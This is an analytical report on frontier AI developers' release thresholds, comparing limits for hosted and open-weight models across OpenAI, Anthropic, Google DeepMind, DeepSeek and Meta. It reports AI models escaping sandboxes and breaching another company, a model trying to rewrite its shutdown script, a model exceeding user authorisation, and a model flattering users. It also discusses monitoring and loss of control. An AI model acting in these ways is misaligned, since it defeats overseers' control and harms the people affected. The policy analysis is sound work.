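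Little is public about which developers test for these worst cases. OpenAI is known to have tested one hosted model, o3, without refusals. Wallace and colleagues used that version to estimate what attackers might get by tricking the service or splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. No developer seems to have published results from a simulated theft, a timed test of its monitoring or a trial shutdown. Some may run these tests privately, but without results, a regulator has no basis for giving a hosted model full credit for being easy to withdraw.

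### From a test result to a safety margin

Tse and colleagues want a larger safety margin for open-weight models and wider uncertainty around estimates of their residual risk, but they don't say how much larger or wider. The fictional trial from the section on setting limits can give some idea. In that trial, novices passed one stage of an attack 4% of the time without the model, and the limit with the model was 6%, a permitted rise of 2 percentage points. For a hosted model whose filter stopped nine in ten attackers, the permitted rise was 20 points.

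Suppose testers give the altered model to 2,000 novices and compare them with 2,000 others without it. The table shows the largest rise the testers could observe and still approve the release, and how that limit changes as they allow for more kinds of error.

| Errors allowed for | Open weights | Hosted, with a reliable filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 points | 20 points |
| Chance variation in the trial (the usual 95% range) | 0.7 points | 18 points |
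| Chance variation, and real attackers who get half as much again from the model as the testers did | 0.1 points | 11.5 points |

With both allowances, the open-weight model passes only if the trial finds almost no effect. The limit is this strict partly because of the trial's size, and a larger trial would loosen it. The rest comes from doubt about the testers' skill, which extra participants can't reduce. The hosted model can pass with a much larger effect, but only as long as the filter works. If its developer expects a bypass to become public, the limit should move some way towards the one in the open-weight column.

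The figure of "half as much again" is invented, and nobody has a good way to replace it. Tse and colleagues say that simulated attacks give an upper bound on what a downloader could extract. O'Brien and colleagues call their own attacks a lower bound on the worst case, which seems the better description, because someone with other tools or a larger budget might succeed where the testers failed. Zhang reports that David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, made the same point to Canada's House of Commons in February 2026, saying that current tests can reveal danger but cannot establish safety. That month Anthropic admitted that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

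If testers try to make a model dangerous and fail, that is still some evidence that it is safe, and the evidence is stronger if the testers are good. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that someone could make its model dangerous. The testers' failure lowers that chance to 7% if they would find such a danger 70% of the time, but only to 15% if they would find it 30% of the time. A developer could estimate that success rate by hiding a known ability in another model and seeing whether the same testers recover it.

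The reason a model fails a test also matters. The altered gpt-oss was bad at hacking largely because it managed its time poorly and gave up early. These weaknesses aren't specific to hacking, so people with ordinary aims may overcome them by writing better software to run the model or by training it to be a better assistant. A company that hosts its model can repeat the test with each new technique and withdraw the model if the result changes, but a company that has published the weights can only warn people.

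## What limits do developers of hosted models set?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish policies for deciding whether a model is safe enough, but none of these policies sets a looser limit for a model because the company could withdraw it. At most, the policies count patching a model or stepping in to stop misuse as one safeguard among several.

Policies of this kind date from 2023. METR first proposed them, and its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one. The table compares the versions that the three companies appear to have in force in December 2026.

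| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Dangers with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research, evasion of oversight |
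| What the company must show | Safeguards that reduce the risk of severe harm far enough | Regular reports on whether benefits justify the risks | An acceptable residual risk, with a safety case at the critical levels |
| Who decides | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Ability to patch or withdraw | Intervention is one safeguard among others | Quick action against misuse is one safeguard among others; no mention of withdrawal | Patching is one safeguard among others; no mention of withdrawal |

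### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model that is Critical in cybersecurity can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

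The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI has to conclude that its safeguards are good enough, but it also sets the standard they have to meet. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards don't set any level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

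Irreversibility matters at an earlier stage, when OpenAI chooses which dangers to track. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and that its harm must be immediate or irreversible. The framework therefore concentrates on the harms that withdrawal does least to prevent, which is a fair reason for giving little weight to the ability to withdraw a model. But OpenAI doesn't lower the thresholds for a model that it cannot withdraw, as its tests of gpt-oss showed.

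In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal duties. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* counts the inability to shut down a model as a form of "loss of control". OpenAI thus treats the ability to shut down a model as something it must keep, but not as a reason to accept more risk at release.

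### Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could deploy a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the danger thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. If it couldn't provide those safeguards immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

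Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. The company argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will no longer be able to do useful safety research. It concedes that this has not yet happened.

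This is a better argument against pausing development than against delaying a release. A company that keeps a finished model in-house for another three months loses revenue and perhaps customers, but its researchers can go on studying the model. The delay would hurt safety research only if it left the company short of money or talented staff.

In its new policy, Anthropic commits only to its own plans, not to its recommendations for the whole industry. For a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make known chemical or biological weapons, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, which include filters, bug bounties and security against theft. It recommends that every developer go further and make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they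 use the service or steal the weights. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

Two pledges to delay survive, and both depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead of every competitor, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all the leading competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs.

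Both pledges apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. A model that crosses only the threshold for biological weapons triggers neither pledge. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it may still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, though any company can do so without a policy.

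Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decisions. If they rely heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The main evidence is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than for each release. A report may cover the models in use on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date could go seven months without being covered. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but Anthropic also judges whether the model meets that condition.

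Anthropic's policy contains no rule on when to withdraw a model. Under the company's 2024 plans for its safeguards, staff would patch a newly found bypass by quickly retraining the filters. If no patch was ready, they would adjust the model's instructions to reinforce its limits. The current policy suggests that developers detect misuse and act on it quickly. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, a week after Fable 5 returned from its government-ordered suspension. None of the five changes in that version concerns withdrawal.

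One threshold does mention irreversible harm. It covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally be sabotage that nobody notices.

### Google's critical levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels for some dangers, to cover harm that is significant but not severe. For weapons, a model reaches the critical level if its help to people with low to medium resources would increase expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. This definition is closer to a risk threshold than those of OpenAI and Anthropic because it refers to expected harm, but Google doesn't quantify that harm.

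Google tests a new frontier model before its first external release. It also sets alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The gap between an alert threshold and the critical level works as a safety margin, though Google doesn't say how wide it is.

Google can release a model that has reached a critical level only after an internal body accepts a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework doesn't name this body. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but calls the new governance section thin, because Google still relies on its own judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

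Google's framework lists "jailbreak detection and patching" as a possible safeguard, alongside monitoring, account moderation and user verification. Google may revise its risk assessment after release in response to incidents, but the process has no step for taking the model down if the revised risk is unacceptable. The framework comes closest to counting reversibility in a model's favor in its treatment of small private releases, which Google thinks may carry much less risk. Google may skip the full assessment when it releases a model to only a few trusted testers.

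Google considers how well society could recover from a stolen model. It reasons that defences against certain weapons are hard to build, that automated defences could adapt to better hacking, and that harm from manipulation would come more slowly. It still recommends the same level of security against theft for all three risks.

Google may also accept a lower level of security if it judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. The framework doesn't state an extra safety margin for such a release.

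### Credit that the policies don't state

The three companies can filter and monitor the use of their hosted models, which already gives them more leeway on risk than an open-weight developer has. A company that claimed further leeway because it can withdraw a model would have to avoid counting its monitoring twice, once for stopping misuse and again for making withdrawal fast.

Leaving withdrawal out of the policies avoids that mistake, but it leaves outsiders with nothing to check. None of the three companies commits to a maximum time between discovering a serious danger and ending access, although the case for a looser limit depends partly on how short that time is.

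### Three decisions in 2026

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview at first and made a wider release later. The restriction seems to have been discretionary, since none of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy appears to have required it. Mythos models are best known for finding security flaws, and Anthropic has no threshold for hacking. The weapons thresholds require filters and better security, which a company can provide while still releasing the model to the public. Restricting access also made the model easier to withdraw, because fewer customers could come to depend on it.

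A published threshold had more influence on GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that the model was Critical in cybersecurity. It paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that new monitoring added about 20% to OpenAI's computing costs. OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September and released it that month, but limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group.

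Astra needed stronger safeguards because it reached the Critical level, but that level didn't specify who should have which functions. OpenAI made that choice itself, which it could do because it hosts the model. It can serve a restricted version to the public and a more capable one to chosen defenders, then move people between the two as it learns more.

In late September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of what users had authorised and for telling them what kind of work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also reports that Jain described a trade-off between a lazy model, which stops at every obstacle, and an overly persistent one, which may exceed its instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

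OpenAI didn't cite any Preparedness threshold for this decision. The thresholds measure what a model can do, whereas Jain was concerned about how the model behaved when it had a task to finish. After a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch, and this decision fits that promise. But without a published standard, outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether its successor will be better.

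The companies seem to have been more cautious with Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra than their thresholds required. That is encouraging, but it also means that outsiders could not have predicted either decision from the policies. The companies could use the same discretion to be more lenient, and the public would have a harder time noticing.

### Harm before any release

A limit that applies only at release can't prevent harm that a model causes during testing. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI hadn't offered either model to the public in the form it was testing, so refusing to release them wouldn't have prevented the breach.

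Use inside the company can also reveal problems that tests have missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the same month, describes a model trained to work for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to write new tests. OpenAI thus successfully withdrew the model from a small group of users before release.

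OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company now reviews a model at three stages. OpenAI tests the model and the safeguards at each stage, and the model can't advance without a safety review.

At the research stage, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model to behave well, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access, behind several layers of isolation, and looks for weaknesses by having its strongest models try to escape.

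At the internal stage, OpenAI's staff use the model for practical work. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that staff can connect a model to more of the internet, the company's code and its internal messages. This access raises the risk, and OpenAI depends more on the model's own behaviour, real-time monitoring and controls in the surrounding software. OpenAI monitors every internal use in which the model can operate other tools.

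The external stage begins when people outside OpenAI get access. The model's good behaviour and the product's built-in controls matter more here, because the company can't isolate a model that customers use on their own computers and accounts. OpenAI monitors most external uses and expects its layers of protection to limit harm or alert staff in time to intervene.

These reviews extend the idea of staged release to a model's development, but they have two weaknesses as limits. OpenAI has not published a score or probability at which a model fails to advance. It also says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's safety committee, which leaves open how often either body is involved.

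OpenAI's Control Room system can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an order to do so, and it blocks all research jobs if the system itself fails. OpenAI built it for research because its public services already had a way to take models down, according to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*. However, the 35 seconds are counted only from when a person or program decides to intervene. If monitoring took two hours to notice a problem, the 35 seconds would be about half a percent of the total exposure, and OpenAI would reduce that exposure far more by halving the detection time than by eliminating the 35-second delay.

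It is too early to know how strictly OpenAI will apply the reviews. After a model in training got past its network restrictions on 20 September, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, which suggests that it is willing to accept some disruption to its work. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published eight days after the incident, argues that no frontier training run of this kind should continue without structured safety documentation. It also calls full safety cases an aspiration, because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

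### Low marks for risk tolerance

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

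All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Similarly, in the table, Anthropic's policy requires a "strong" argument and Google's requires "acceptable" residual risk.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies kept discretion over whether to release or pause a model by using phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". They also found it unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Scores varied more for governance than for risk analysis. Combining the best practices found across the companies would give a score of 75% for governance, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. Companies can copy governance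 practices such as risk officers and audits from banks, but nobody has yet worked out how to measure the chance of an AI catastrophe.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. They took their criteria from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues. Campos and Papadatos helped write both papers, so the study partly measures how closely companies follow its authors' own recommendations. It also predates the current versions of Anthropic's and Google's policies. Anthropic might lose points today for giving up its pledge to pause, and gain some for the external reviews that its policy now requires in certain cases.

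### Who should be able to move the limit?

Stelling and colleagues observe that some commitments have weakened over time without a clear justification. Fixing a limit in advance should prevent this.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows why outsiders worry. On 10 February 2026, the company reported that its latest model hadn't crossed the threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later and revised the threshold again in April and July. Under the July wording, a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors hold overall progress steady. OpenAI similarly announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, just as one of its models approached the highest level for the first time.

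The timing doesn't prove that either company moved a limit for convenience. Developers also discover that a threshold is badly defined when models get close to it, and it is hard to measure how much AI itself contributes to the pace of AI progress. Anthropic publishes a log that explains its changes, but readers can't easily tell from it whether a correction was necessary or just convenient.

The companies' best reply is that detailed rules become outdated quickly. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required tests every three months and a sixfold safety buffer based on the scale of training. Anthropic dropped both a year later because staff were running tests often instead of improving them, and nobody could measure the buffer with confidence. If a law had fixed those rules for ten years, Anthropic would have had to spend effort on tests it no longer believed in.

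This reply works well for tests and safeguards, but less well for the amount of risk a company accepts. If one chance in 10,000 a year of a mass-casualty attack was too high in 2024, a better benchmark in 2026 doesn't make it acceptable. A large new benefit might, or evidence that a pause would let a more reckless competitor take the lead, as Anthropic argues. But those are reasons to debate the limit openly with people who don't profit from the answer. A company could revise its tests as often as it liked, but keep its risk tolerance in a separate document that only an outside body may loosen. It could also apply any looser limit only to models whose training began after the change.

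Outside scrutiny of developers is increasing, but it doesn't yet extend to the limits they set. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI gave four independent organisations, including METR, access to its models, code and monitoring systems in November 2026. Their task is to look for failures and publish reports, but OpenAI hasn't given them a veto over releases.

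OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that developers adopt common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the limits could change as safety techniques improve. Common limits would weaken the argument that a careful company only loses ground to its competitors. But the proposal doesn't settle who would enforce them, and it would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

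## What limits have been set or proposed for models anyone can download?

DeepSeek hosts its models and also publishes their weights, mostly under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter them. It therefore has to decide whether a model that is safe enough to host is also safe enough to publish. On 3 December 2026, the company published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that hosting a model and publishing its weights now need separate approvals.

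DeepSeek hasn't closed any particular model under the policy (Exame, 2026), and it still intends to publish weights. Its stated reasons for publishing them closely follow those in Tse and colleagues' November 2026 framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI: faster research, economic innovation, outside inspection, local control of data, and defences that users can adapt. For its categories of unacceptable harm, DeepSeek refers to an earlier framework that Concordia AI helped write. The policy is therefore an early sign of how a large developer might apply Concordia AI's advice.

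### DeepSeek's three levels

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. Loss of control means humans can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. Examples include a model that copies itself, deceives people or resists changes to its goals, according to 赵's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026).

For each kind of risk, testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards make the risk acceptable. A model's tendencies are less reassuring if anyone can download it, because someone who wants help with malware can retrain it to stop refusing. Those tendencies still matter for loss of control, since most people who download a model mean no harm and will run it largely unchanged.

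DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest downloadable models and the leading closed ones. It uses the result to assign the model one of three levels for each kind of risk.

| Level | Ability in one risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the usual safety assessments |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without service filters, and committee approval; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
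| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, a record of that margin, and committee approval |

A red line marks an outcome the developer treats as unacceptable, and the analysis estimates how close the model's remaining risk comes to it. At L2, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that keep working after release.

DeepSeek grades each area separately and ignores overall rankings. A model could trail the best closed models in most subjects and still be at L3 for hacking, and a single L3 grade is enough to trigger the strictest conditions, according to Inc. Russia. The levels also change whenever a rival releases a stronger model, so they depend on other companies' decisions as well as on the danger itself.

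DeepSeek requires the safety margin at L3 only for publishing the weights, so its limit for the most capable models is stricter for downloads than for its own service. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that DeepSeek has less control over a published model and that the filters on its servers don't come with the weights. DeepSeek in effect accepts less risk when it can't withdraw a model, while the three companies in the previous section don't explicitly treat the ability to withdraw a model as a reason to accept more.

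If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). DeepSeek could still host a model whose weights it refuses to publish.

### What the policy leaves open

The most detailed account of the policy, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), lists the size of the safety margin among the problems the whole industry has yet to solve. With a red line at one chance in 10,000 a year, an estimate of one in 11,000 would leave a margin that staff could record, but it would be far too small to allow for the likely errors.

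DeepSeek acknowledges, in a passage quoted in Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, that the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still at an early stage. For each harm, staff must record its severity, likelihood and uncertainty, what the model adds to existing risk, and its contribution to the cumulative total. The last item is a sensible guard against many small increases adding up, but none of the press accounts mentions a limit on the total.

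刘 and 赵 report that DeepSeek will test every model intended for download with its service filters switched off, whereas 程 lists this test among the conditions for L2. The test should cover every model intended for download, because filters can make a large difference. ChinaTechNews reports that in November 2026 Concordia AI published an assessment in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

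However, switching off the filters shows how the model behaves as published, but doesn't show what it could do after somebody retrained it. Tse and colleagues want developers to test retrained versions, and OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. None of the press accounts describes DeepSeek's testers retraining a model. If they don't, a model could pass at L2 or L3 because it refuses dangerous requests, then lose that protection within days of publication.

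DeepSeek will also rely on licences and terms of use that cover the four kinds of risk. It isn't obvious how these fit with the MIT licence, which doesn't forbid any particular use.

Most of the people who apply the policy work for DeepSeek. The committee that approves downloads at L2 and above has at least seven members, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. Several of those teams have reasons to favor a release. 刘 notes that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

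Outsiders should at least learn more than they used to, because DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with each release. The card must confirm that staff assessed the model under the policy, summarise the results and give the reasons for the decision. This would be a change for the Chinese industry. In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to Actualno.

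Some outside groups already test DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's assessment, while the Beijing company Fangcun AI tested a later model without funding or special access from DeepSeek, as The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports. Neither group can veto a release. Since Concordia AI helped write the red lines, it would also be useful for someone else to check how DeepSeek applies them.

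### A lower limit for open weights

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework as advice for developers in general, but it applies only to open-weight models that approach or match the frontier in some dangerous ability, to avoid burdening other developers who publish models. They searched the earlier framework, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, for steps that work only if the developer keeps control after release. For a model of intermediate risk, that framework relied on identity checks for customers, filters on requests and answers, and oversight of where the model runs, all of which a developer gives up when it publishes the weights.

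To decide where the limit for an open-weight model should be, Tse and colleagues recommend looking at four dimensions:

- The deployment environment is the setting in which people run the model, including its rules, its users and any oversight.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless user or a flaw in the model.
- The enabling capability is the ability that makes the harm possible. The most important abilities are "bottlenecks", without which the harm couldn't happen.
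- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for example because companies that make DNA to order check what customers are ordering.

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb. Developers should judge the dimensions together instead of setting a separate test for each.

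Publishing a model's weights makes three problems worse. A hospital, a bank and a hobbyist may all run the same model without common oversight. More people can misuse it, and well-meaning users can accidentally weaken its safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless data. A flaw in a popular model also spreads to the products that other companies build on it. In judging how dangerous the model is, the relevant ability is the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

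A developer that follows this advice should avoid counting the effect of retraining twice. As an invented example, suppose a hosted model may score up to 60 on a test of hacking skill, and retraining typically adds 10 points. If testers examine only the unaltered model, the limit for open weights should fall to 50 to allow for retraining, and then further, perhaps to 45, because more people will have the model and nobody can monitor them. If testers examine the retrained model, its score already includes the effect of retraining, so only the second reduction applies and the limit should be 55. Tse and colleagues don't say how large either reduction should be.

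They also mention, in favour of open weights, that some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, which can weaken those models' safeguards too, and that community efforts to find and fix threats may eventually justify raising the limit for open models. A developer should start with a strict limit and loosen it later, because nobody can reverse the release of open weights, and tightening a loose limit would affect only models not yet published.

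Societal resilience is the hardest of the four dimensions to apply. The framework refers to the society that receives the model at the time of release, but a published model reaches every society and remains available as conditions change. If nine out of ten DNA companies screened their orders, an attacker could order from the tenth. For a disease that crosses borders, a developer should assume something close to the weakest protection anywhere, even if its own country is well prepared. Local preparations count for more against harms such as fraud, because a country that fails to prepare mostly puts its own people at risk.

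Some of this work has to happen before training. Tse and colleagues want developers to estimate how much more dangerous a planned model would be without its safeguards. They cite evidence that this gap grows with model size, so a developer that intends to publish the weights may need to choose a smaller model, which is much easier to do before paying for the training run. They also recommend new tests whenever the form of release changes, so a developer shouldn't publish a hosted model's weights based on its old test results.

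### Green, yellow and red

The assessment places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the published model and for any uncensored or hostile versions others might make. The developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and watch for reports of harm.

In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the sites that host the weights take further measures. The developer could release the model in stages, give access to vetted researchers, allow downloads by approved users, or host the model while it decides whether to release the weights. The developer cannot recall a file once an approved user has downloaded it, so a model that would pose an intolerable risk if it leaked should stay on the developer's servers.

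In the red zone, a model has crossed a red line, and the developer should suspend or postpone the release until a new evaluation.

The zones have no numerical boundaries, and Tse and colleagues expect developers to reach different conclusions about the same model, depending on how much risk each will tolerate. These differences would matter less if a developer could withdraw a model after publishing it. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models that belong in the red zone, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging its model to be green. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Real companies would probably make some of the same mistakes, which would lower the figure, but one company's misjudgment would still be enough to make a dangerous model available to everyone. This is a strong reason for common thresholds, which the framework calls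 for but doesn't yet provide.

A developer may also discover only after publishing a model that it belongs in the red zone. Tse and colleagues then advise "ecosystem-level responses", because the developer can no longer withdraw the model. These include monitoring modified versions on public sites, sharing early warnings, and studying misuse of similar hosted models for clues about how people are misusing the published one. They also mention hidden marks that might help trace modified copies, though such marks are hard to preserve when users can alter the model. DeepSeek similarly plans to follow press reports and research about its published models and to take complaints from the public.

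These measures can help people defend themselves, but none removes the dangerous model. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* cites Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out after release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. Its hosts eventually took it down, but copies still circulate.

### Should the limits cover loss of control?

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing the weights makes it worse. They would add it if such evidence appeared. This is a little inconsistent, because the red lines they borrow include loss of control.

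Their reason concerns how likely a model is to escape control, but a limit on risk should also depend on what anyone could do if it did. A developer that noticed a hosted model resisting shutdown could end access for every customer. If the weights were public, the developer could warn people, but it would have to rely on everyone with a copy to stop running the model. Even if both kinds of release were equally likely to go wrong, the published model could do harm for longer.

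Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek's model also provides some evidence about how likely loss of control is. If filters reduced attempts to rewrite a shutdown script from 40% to 12%, people who ran the model without them would see more than three times as many attempts. This was only one kind of test, and an attempt in a test is far from a catastrophe. Still, the result is enough to justify listing loss of control as a risk, as DeepSeek and Meta have done.

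### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues use the staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 to illustrate alternatives to publishing a model's weights immediately. Because the model's abilities could help both attackers and defenders, Z.AI first gave access to vetted security partners, then offered the model through an API, and only then released the full weights.

Z.AI thus had two chances to stop, one before opening the API and one before publishing the weights. If the partners had found something alarming, Z.AI could have ended their access, and almost nobody else would have had the model. A problem during the API stage would have affected more people, but Z.AI could still have patched or withdrawn the model for everyone.

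The framework gives no dates for these steps, so readers can't tell how long the hosted stage lasted. It also doesn't describe any result that would have led Z.AI to keep the weights private. A staged release protects people only if the developer is willing to cancel the last stage, and an outsider can't tell whether a developer was cautious or had already chosen a publication date.

The kind of access the partners had matters as much as how long they had it. Unless they could retrain the model, they learned little about what a malicious user could do with a downloaded copy. The release is a good example of how a developer can widen access in stages, but it offers little evidence of how strict the final decision was.

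### One standard for open and closed release

Meta applies the same risk levels to hosted and downloadable models. Its testers first estimate the risk without safeguards. A model is rated High if its release could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by finding and exploiting flaws in popular software that a team of experts would need a month or more to find. Meta may release such a model only if safeguards reduce the risk to Moderate or below.

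The same rule should lead to different decisions about hosting a model and publishing its weights. Suppose filters and account checks would reduce a High model's risk to Moderate. Meta could then host the model, but it couldn't use those safeguards to justify publishing the weights. For that, it would need safeguards that survive retraining, and no developer has shown that it has reliable ones. If Meta applies the rule strictly, it should therefore keep the weights of nearly all High models private, even without a separate limit for open weights.

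The planned form of release can also change a model's risk level. A model can be Critical if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta couldn't reduce that risk in the proposed form of release. The same model might be only High as a hosted service, in which case Meta could lower the level by changing its release plans, without changing the model.

This approach is simpler than a lower capability limit, and it avoids the double counting described above. But it doesn't explicitly allow for the chance that the assessment is wrong. If Meta estimates that two models have the same Moderate risk, it may host one and release the other for download, although it could correct a mistake only with the hosted model. Meta does want the remaining risk to be acceptable for the particular form of deployment. That leaves room for a larger safety margin for downloadable models, but the framework doesn't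 specify one.

Another gap in Meta's framework is that it covers catastrophes whose effects are immediate or impossible to remedy, but leaves harms that develop gradually to other company processes. The earlier calculations showed that withdrawal helps most against gradual harms, so publishing the weights gives up the most protection against them. Meta does include large-scale automated scams, which could build up over months, but a model that slowly weakened security in other ways might never reach the framework's thresholds.

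Meta's Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to release a model, under the board's supervision. Meta promises to update its public risk report promptly if circumstances change, for example if it publishes the weights of a model that it previously only hosted. It doesn't promise to update the report before publishing the weights, when outside experts could still point out a mistake in time.

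### Making developers earn openness

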